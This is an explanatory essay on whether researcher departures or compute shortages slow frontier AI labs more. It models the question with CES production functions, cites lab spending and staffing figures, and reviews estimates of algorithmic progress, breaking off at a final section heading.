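# Do researcher departures slow frontier AI more than limits on compute?

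## Departures, compute and what it means to slow progress

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The companies, or divisions of companies, that develop such models are called labs. The best-known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX), and China has several more, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They all compete for two scarce inputs: people who know how to build better models, and compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them, and their running time.

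AI labs keep losing researchers and running short of chips. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, and that two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from its competitor SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Judging which shortage holds back AI more requires first knowing what researchers and chips each contribute.

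### How a lab makes a frontier model

The leading labs keep most of their methods for building models secret. Open projects publish theirs, and although their models are usually somewhat weaker, the broad sequence of steps is probably much the same. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the making of a model with 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

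Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of data, takes most of the compute in the final sequence of runs, so the K2 Team used small experiments to settle its main choices beforehand. They fitted a rule for the learning rate (how strongly each step of training adjusts the model) on several smaller model sizes. To choose the mixture of training data, they had to judge how far to trust small tests. They relied on the scores they predicted at full scale rather than those they measured in the tests, and chose a mixture heavy in web text.

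The team then did the large training run, on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and enabled the model to handle longer texts. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the model, for skills such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In this method, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever worked. Finally, the team merged the five versions and trained the merged model on worked examples aimed at weaknesses found in testing.

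Final training runs take weeks, but most of the compute goes into working out what to run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 47 days for pre-training and mid-training, on up to 1,024 chips, and about nine days for post-training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 family and found that 82% went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. The share was 68.5% for pre-training and above 90% for every kind of post-training.

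Commercial labs look similar. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending.

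Compute has three uses. Training compute goes into a model's final training, experimental compute into the trial runs before and alongside it, and inference compute into running the finished model, for customers or for the lab's own work. These uses overlap. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a form of training, but it consists largely of running the model to produce attempts. Producing those attempts took 87% of the energy used in the reasoning-specific post-training of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

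Labs can also move chips from one job to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week its researchers' use of chips for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A lab short of chips can therefore decide, to some extent, whether the shortage affects its customers, its next big training run or its experiments.

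Every step needs people, but some need more than others. Once the plan and the chips are in place, a large training run needs few people. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, suggests that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3. Deciding what goes into the run takes far more work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D into six kinds of task: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. AI agents now do much of the building and running, but OpenAI says its people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

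### What a senior researcher takes along

When a researcher leaves, the lab keeps its code, data and chips but, according to Axios, loses that person's judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and ability to recruit other sought-after scientists.

Judgement matters because experiments use so much of the compute. A researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips, and bad choices can waste months of compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names this "research taste" as an area where people still have the advantage over models. But the essay also gives the best argument against overrating it, which is that AI rarely advances by flashes of insight. Between the rare big ideas, Anthropic argues, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, so progress at large scale is "mostly a function of tools and resources". If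 that is right, a lab with plenty of chips can lose a celebrated researcher without slowing much.

Experience is harder to get from books. Hugging Face found that promising results from small tests sometimes failed to carry over to large ones, and its team restarted the main run of one model after a trillion tokens. According to its guide, people learn training by doing it, and a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Expertise depends on compute more than the usual debate allows, because only labs with very large clusters can give people experience of very large runs. A lab that stays short of chips will eventually be short of experts too.

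Researchers who leave can recruit former colleagues, so one exit can lead to several. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic soon afterwards (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows*).

Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Such prices are evidence of what a researcher is worth to one lab, rather than of how much the whole field depends on a few people. The buyer may be paying partly to keep the researcher from a rival, which adds nothing to the frontier.

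### One lab's pace and the frontier's pace

A loss can easily slow the lab that suffers it without slowing the frontier, meaning the best model that any lab has.

Suppose lab A leads and lab B reaches each level of capability two months later. If A stopped making progress, the frontier would not advance for two months, until B matched A's last model. After that, B would lead. Any setback at A would therefore delay the frontier by at most two months, whether A lost staff or chips.

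The reasoning assumes that B's pace doesn't depend on A's, which is only roughly true. Denain and Wu list several ways followers learn from leaders: publications, rumours, training on a leading model's output, or just knowing that something can be done. While A is stalled, B has less to learn from, so the loss could exceed two months.

Researchers who leave one frontier lab often join another, which can offset the loss to the frontier as a whole. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures published by Nolan. At least 60% therefore went to another frontier lab, and the colleagues they left presumably retained much of their shared knowledge. The frontier could even gain if the leavers find more chips or a better team. It could also lose, because research programmes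 depend on trust and on teams that work together for a long time, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out, and frequent exits interrupt projects. The frontier loses more when a researcher leaves the field or joins a start-up with few chips than when one moves to a rival lab.

Chips move between labs too, but a chip can work on only one job at a time. If Anthropic lacks chips because OpenAI or Google holds them, those chips are still doing frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a lab with enough money could try to acquire some of that compute.

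A shortage of total supply differs from a shortage at one lab because there may be no unaffected runner-up to take over. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to AI capabilities if growth in compute slowed. In the model, slower compute growth holds back capabilities directly and also slows algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gives more capability for the same compute, because that progress depends on spending on compute too. The nearest equivalent among people would be an exodus from AI research altogether, rather than moves between labs.

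### Measuring a delay

Outsiders see a lab's models rather than its research, so they usually judge how fast it is progressing by its release dates, its rank or its distance from the leader.

Missed release dates are the easiest sign of slower progress to spot. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 for release the following month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. But a lab chooses its own dates, and a miss may only mean that the date was too ambitious. Dates also slip for reasons unrelated to staff or chips. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident. By then, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or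 Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described as a potential brake on the whole industry. Some models may never be released. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think that their strongest internal models are safe to release, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relayed in November.

Comparing labs by rank requires a common scale, and the company Artificial Analysis publishes one, the Intelligence Index, which currently combines nine tests. But scores near the top are close. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded that in mid-July 2026 the top three models came from three labs and were within three points of each other, and that the number of labs with a model above 50 had risen from two to six in about six weeks. A lab could have kept exactly to its own schedule and still dropped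 several places. The index itself also changes; in June Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Such a revision can lower the rank of a lab that is weak at those tasks, even if its model has not changed.

Months behind the leader is the most useful of these measures because it expresses delay in units of time, but it varies widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Converting points to months is also unreliable. Epoch AI puts the average lag between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four months, or eight points, in 2026. But it also found that the frontier has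 advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months.

Rankings can't show whether the frontier as a whole has slowed, because a shortage that slowed every lab equally would leave their order unchanged. Only an absolute measure of pace, such as those 14 points a year, could show that. Even then, Epoch AI has warned that more frequent releases can make progress look faster when the underlying pace hasn't changed.

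### Three obstacles to an answer

Even with a perfect measure of delay, researcher departures and compute limits would still differ in size. Despite its famous departures, Google DeepMind was hiring about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zeki figures reported by Nolan. At that rate, the lab also gained staff in language models and multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text), even though 19.2% of leavers specialised in them and only 15.6% of joiners did. Nolan describes a net loss in this field, but that compares shares rather than headcount. Any loss would have come from differences between the people who left and those who joined.

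Compute shortages are rarely outright losses either. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a lab that is short of compute typically has far more than it did a year earlier and wants still more. One could compare the effect of having 1% fewer researchers with that of having 1% fewer chips, which depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Or one could compare a typical year's departures with a typical year's shortfall of chips. Researchers could matter more per head and still account for less of the delay if labs replace most of those who leave but can't replace the missing chips.

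Poor results also cause people to leave labs. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by the time of the June exits, Google's models had already lost their top places on the leaderboards and its releases lagged those of its rivals. Employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was one reason colleagues left. Exits and poor results will therefore be correlated partly because poor results cause exits. Axios reports that top researchers care about access to compute when they choose where to work, so a shortage of chips can also cause departures, and the delay that follows may then be blamed on the departures rather than the shortage.

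Finally, models appear months after the work that produced them. Denain and Wu allow for this by matching each period's spending on compute with the models released a quarter later. The effects of decisions can take longer to appear. According to Nolan, one DeepMind engineer traced the lab's troubles in 2026 to its failure to put coding first in the summer of 2025. The departures of June 2026 therefore can't have caused much of the weakness visible that month, and a strong model released soon after a researcher leaves may be largely that researcher's work. The effect of a departure takes at least several months to appear, and by then the lab will usually have hired other people and bought more chips.

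## Economic models of research staff and compute

To estimate how far output falls when one of two inputs runs short, economists use data to fit a function relating output to both inputs, then reduce each input in turn in the model. For AI research, the two inputs are experimental compute and effective research labour, which is a lab's research staff weighted by how much each person contributes.

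### The CES production function

The usual choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is research output, K is experimental compute and L is effective research labour. For simplicity, each is measured relative to a lab's starting level, so a lab that loses half its compute goes from K = 1 to K = 0.5. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at that starting point. If γ is 0.7, the first 1% cut in compute lowers research output by about 0.7%, and the first 1% cut in labour lowers it by about 0.3%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), sets how those effects change as one input becomes scarcer. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ in a more convenient form, and the outer exponent, 1/ρ, ensures that doubling both inputs doubles output.

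When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use the limiting case, the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one increasingly limits how much the other can add to output. As σ approaches zero, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input, and adding more of the other has no effect. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could in principle lose one entirely and still produce something.

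Research staff and compute could be either substitutes or complements in AI research. Researchers with fewer chips can design their tests more carefully, or answer a question with a smaller model. But an idea that works in small tests eventually needs a large test, which more thought can't replace.

If researchers and compute have equal weights, a lab that loses half of either one keeps 71% of its research output at an elasticity of substitution of 1 (the square root of 0.5). It keeps 67% at an elasticity of 0.5, 73% at 2.58 and 50% when the elasticity is close to zero. Which loss is worse therefore depends on the weights and on how much of each input the lab loses, not on the elasticity alone.

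### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but σ also matters for human researchers. Their data cover 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one lab in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

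Outsiders can't observe a lab's research output directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what labs bought. A lab that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will keep buying chips and hiring staff until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If compute then becomes cheaper relative to wages, the lab will shift towards compute, and the size of the shift depends on σ. For the CES function, this works out as:

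ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is the slope of the line that relates compute per person to the relative price of people (w/r). If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 1 doubles its compute per person and keeps the same split of spending between staff and compute. A lab with an elasticity of 2.58 buys about six times as much compute per person, and one with an elasticity of zero keeps compute per person the same.

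Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and chips easy to substitute for each other.

But labs had another reason to buy more compute per person. Their largest models kept growing, and so did the cost of testing an idea at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

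E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A lab that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of a calculation fell. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

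The same 27 observations thus imply either that people can easily make up for missing compute or that they can't make up for it at all. Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. They point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the slope, but it changed a great deal. This would be a good argument for the second version if the data on research compute were better.

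Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. One news report put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1:3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about 9:1.

An error in the ratio's level has little effect on the baseline estimate, because the regression's constant term absorbs any constant error. Each lab also has its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between labs. Drift in the ratio over the decade would affect the estimate, and Whitfill and Wu had no way to check for it.

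The problem is much worse for the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once training compute cancels out, the slope shows only whether headcount moved with wages and chip prices, after allowing for the size of training runs. Headcount hardly moved, but this is weak evidence that people can't replace experiments. Having training compute on both sides also undermines the argument for preferring the second version, because adding a variable that is already part of the quantity to be explained can change the slope whichever version is right.

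Most of the other data are rough too. The headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise largely from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each lab used. When a lab released no major model in a year, they reused its training compute figure from the year before.

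Whitfill and Wu also reran the analysis in several ways. The baseline estimate was 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 for the years since 2020. It fell to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. The second version's estimate stayed close to or below zero in every rerun, although its wider margin of error includes values up to about 0.7.

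An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable working assumption, mostly because it lies between two estimates that are both hard to trust. But the comparison between departures and compute shortages depends more on other numbers than on this elasticity.

### Weights and the size of the loss

This example assumes, purely for illustration, an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and research labour, and a weight of 0.7 on compute. A lab with 30% less compute than it planned would keep 0.7^0.7, or 78%, of its research output. For departures to reduce output as much, the leavers would have to account for about 56% of the lab's effective research labour, because the remaining 44% gives 0.44^0.3, which is also about 0.78.

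The table shows how this figure changes with the weight and the elasticity. Each entry is the share of effective research labour whose loss would set a lab back as much as a 30% compute shortfall.

| Weight on compute | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 50% | 56% | 63% |

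Across the three right-hand columns, changing the weight makes far more difference than changing the elasticity. The weights stop mattering only when the elasticity is close to zero. In that case, the larger percentage loss, whether of staff or compute, always does more harm, provided the two were in balance to begin with. If a lab had more researchers than its compute could support, and neither could replace the other, it could lose some researchers without slowing its research.

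A fairly ordinary delay can leave a fast-growing lab with 30% less compute than it planned. If a lab plans to quadruple its compute every year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute is growing, chips that arrive three months late leave it 30% below plan. At OpenAI's threefold growth, a delay of about four months causes the same shortfall.

Losing 56% of effective research labour would be far more unusual, unless a few people do much of the research. Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as equally productive, so their estimates can't show how much a lab would lose with its best researchers. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and the best ten account for a fifth of its effective research labour. If all ten leave, and compute has a weight of 0.7, the lab keeps 94% of its research output. A 9% compute shortfall would reduce output by the same amount. For a lab that quadruples its compute every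 year, that shortfall is equivalent to a delay of about 25 days.

This calculation may undervalue senior researchers, because it treats them as larger amounts of ordinary labour. Some of them mainly make the lab's compute more useful. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, for example, x depends on how well people can judge a large model from small tests, which depends partly on experience. If a departure reduces x by 20%, the lab has in effect lost 20% of its experiments. With a weight of 0.7 and an elasticity of 1, that would reduce its research output by 14%, compared with 6% if it lost 20% of its labour. Nobody has measured how much x depends on particular people, and a lab that writes down its methods and trains several people to use them should be less exposed.

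In Whitfill and Wu's full model, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on research output, F, through F^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some work. If λ were 0.5, a 22% fall in research output would slow algorithmic progress by only 12%. A λ below 1 reduces the effects of losing researchers and losing compute in the same way, so it doesn't change which loss is worse.

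Unlike a departure, a compute shortage can shrink the final training run as well as the experiments. A lab can protect the final run at the expense of its experiments. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu found for final runs, a lab with 30% less R&D compute could keep its final run at full size by cutting everything else by 33% to 39%. Research compute would then fall by somewhat more than the 30% in the example.

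These figures are all for a single lab. With two equal labs, again with a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, if a fifth of one lab's effective research labour moves to the other, the first lab's research output falls by about 6% and the second's rises by about 6%. Their combined output falls by less than half a percent, and the frontier may speed up if the second lab was already ahead. If the same people leave the field instead, combined output falls by about 3%.

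### What labs' spending implies about the weights

The reasoning Whitfill and Wu used to infer the elasticity also implies that compute's weight equals its share of the research budget, if a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price and spends its money sensibly. For example, compute would have a weight of 0.7 at a lab that spends $70 on compute for every $30 on researchers.

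An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), estimated the weights from results rather than spending. It used published computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 that classified images or located objects in them, and compared models from around the same time to estimate how strongly performance was associated with compute and with the strength of the research team. In the combined data on 136 models, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30%. Across all versions of the analysis, compute's implied share of an efficient research budget was between 29% and 44%.

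With an elasticity of 1 and weights in that range, losing 14% to 24% of effective research labour would slow progress as much as a 30% compute shortfall. Researchers would then matter considerably more than in the illustration.

Besiroglu and colleagues had one clear advantage over Whitfill and Wu because they tried to measure how good researchers were instead of counting them. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from information about the authors, and used the network's internal score as a measure of human capital. As they acknowledge, this score has no natural unit, so it's hard to say what 1% more human capital means. Rescaling the score could change the estimated weight on people even if the facts stayed the same. Their models also come from a period when a notable result needed far less compute than it does now, and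 the study covers vision rather than language.

Compute's share of spending is larger in recent accounts from labs. Epoch AI collected figures from the stock-market filings of two Chinese labs. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff, so compute was 75% of the two combined. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff, which put compute at 72%. Excluding final training runs, using Denain and Wu's estimates, lowers both shares to about 70%.

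That is very close to the illustrative weight, but the match is partly luck. The staff figures cover whole companies, and counting only researchers would raise compute's share. Both labs are also much smaller than the leading American labs, which probably pay their researchers more.

Compute's share of Anthropic's research spending is less clear. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-compute costs. Compute's share would then be at least 59%, and higher if costs unrelated to research were excluded. But these figures came from press reports of the company's projections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, an operating loss of $8.06 billion, and $7.33 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. That leaves about $5.3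 billion for everything else, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate. If $2.7 billion of the compute went to serving customers, as Epoch AI thought, the minimum share for R&D compute drops to about 46%.

Compute fell from about 58% of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 to about 53% in the first half of 2026, even as the compute bill grew quickly, so it isn't obviously crowding out the company's other costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute and infrastructure spending for that half as $8.945 billion, and the revenue and operating loss in the same report imply $8 billion in other operating costs. It is unclear how much of that $8 billion paid for researchers, but it would be a mistake to assume that staff costs are negligible at a leading lab.

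A weight of 0.7 is therefore plausible for a frontier lab, though values from 0.5 to 0.8 are hard to rule out on these accounts. This range is higher than the 29% to 44% for computer vision, which could mean that compute has become more important. Both of Whitfill and Wu's versions can explain such a rise. Labs may have switched to compute because it became cheap, or they may have had to buy more because experiments became bigger.

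### When spending is a poor guide

An input's share of a lab's budget reflects its marginal value, the value of a little more or less of it, only if the lab can freely adjust how much it buys. Labs often can't do this with compute. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's compute contracts run for years and require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. Its commitments total $637 billion. If Anthropic ordered too much, it would still have to pay, and its spending would overstate what the last chips were worth to it.

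Shortages cause the opposite error, because a lab that would buy more chips at the current price but can't get them values additional chips above that price. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so money is unlikely to be what limits it in the short run. If it is short of compute, compute's share of its budget probably understates how much compute matters to it.

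Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is more informative about the value of compute than the long contracts. Fried reported that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, up from $1.25 billion a few months earlier, and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. As long as Anthropic keeps renting capacity it could soon give up, that capacity is presumably worth at least its price to the company. But some of that value comes from serving customers rather than from research.

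The price of an Nvidia chip reflects what the last chip is worth to a lab that can buy freely, because the lab keeps buying until another chip isn't worth the price. This holds even though Nvidia dominates the market and can charge well above its costs, which makes the price a poor guide to what the chip cost to make.

Pay is harder to interpret, especially for top researchers. A lab can hire more engineers at roughly the going rate, but a particular researcher has no exact substitute, so the two sides have to bargain. Suppose a researcher would add $100 million a year to the value of lab A, and A would lose another $50 million a year in sales if the researcher joined lab B. A would rationally pay up to $150 million a year. If B offers $100 million, the researcher can get at least that from A. If B isn't hiring and the best alternative pays $5 million, A may need to offer only a little more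 than $5 million for the same work.

A very high salary is therefore good evidence that a lab expects to lose a lot if the researcher goes elsewhere. But the $50 million in the example measures A's loss to a rival, not a loss to the frontier as a whole. Pay can also understate the lab's expected loss, because researchers who care about its mission or its supply of chips may turn down a better offer.

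Even the most expensive researchers now cost little compared with chips. Google's deal to bring back Shazeer cost more than $2 billion, over 40% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $2 billion in about two weeks. Some of those chips serve customers, so the comparison overstates the gap between researcher pay and spending on research compute, but pay would have to rise very fast to keep pace.

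A lab's spending on star researchers can understate their importance. If a lab gets a researcher worth $1 billion for $50 million, only the $50 million appears in its accounts. Such bargains are most likely when few labs can make a serious rival bid, or when the lab itself doesn't know how good the researcher is. Several rich labs now compete for the same well-known people, so bargains are probably rarer among famous researchers than among those whose work outsiders haven't seen.

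High pay also doesn't guarantee that a lab will keep someone. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, known as one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, was leaving the company in September 2026. Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models, so any harm from the departure will fall mainly on later models. If an offer spreads pay over several years and the researcher leaves early, the lab normally keeps the rest of the headline amount and can spend it on a replacement or on chips.

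## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

A new frontier model usually beats last year's because its developer used more training compute and better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing equally capable models from different dates. If a 2025 model matches a 2024 model but took a sixth of the compute to train, methods became six times as efficient in a year.

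The same comparison can be made in reverse, between models trained with equal compute. GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model OpenAI released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the later model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from this case that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

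Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is the part of AI progress that growth in compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists measure as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Measured this way, algorithmic progress includes things few people would call algorithms, such as better training data, as well as any errors in the compute figures.

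### An estimate of sixfold a year

Individual tests are a poor basis for long comparisons because models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and chose the numbers so that the gap between the two predicted the model's score. They then related capability to compute:

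C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b represents the quality of its methods. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes k hard to estimate from the whole sample. Ho and colleagues instead estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the small and large versions use the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute.

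The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To match one year's rise in b through compute alone, a lab would have to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Overall frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods therefore account for roughly 54% of the gain, and compute for the other 46%. Compute's share implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth for notable models cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A fairly even split wouldn't be unusual for computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes an earlier survey of fields such as chess, go and physics simulation, where gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

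But the estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold annual gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the second figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, and they put the contribution of methods at 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. Anson Ho's own best guess, given later in Epoch AI's newsletter, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

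Published estimates also agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months, but notes that one of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

### Why compute can matter most when methods drive progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If outsiders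 have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have probably underestimated the improvement in methods.

Kaplan also compares several OpenAI models, in figures relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, but GPT-4o gets 127 on Anthropic's combined capability score and o1 gets 142.5. Most of that difference presumably comes from reinforcement learning, which was a new method for this purpose but also used extra compute, both in training and in generating longer answers.

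Pre-training has also been improving quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the lab's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger runs, better data and better methods all lower the loss, so the figures alone can't show which of them caused the acceleration.

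Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of the account, because a lab's final training runs can be small compared with all the computing it does. The final training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours and cost roughly $160 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so a run of that size would account for less than 2% of the quarter's bill. Much of the rest served customers, but the remainder could still pay for many experiments.

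Labs need those experiments because they can't tell in advance which ideas will work at full scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Some methods also work only once models are good enough. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because they had become good enough to sometimes succeed. A researcher with the same idea in 2019 probably could not have made it work.

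Even if every gain came from better methods, compute could still limit the pace of progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.45 on compute, slightly below the range that labs' spending suggests. Under this formula, a 30% shortage of research compute would slow progress by 15%, as much as losing about 25% of research labour. The weights are assumptions, but they show how progress attributed entirely to better methods can depend heavily on both researchers and compute.

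### Advances that pay off only at scale

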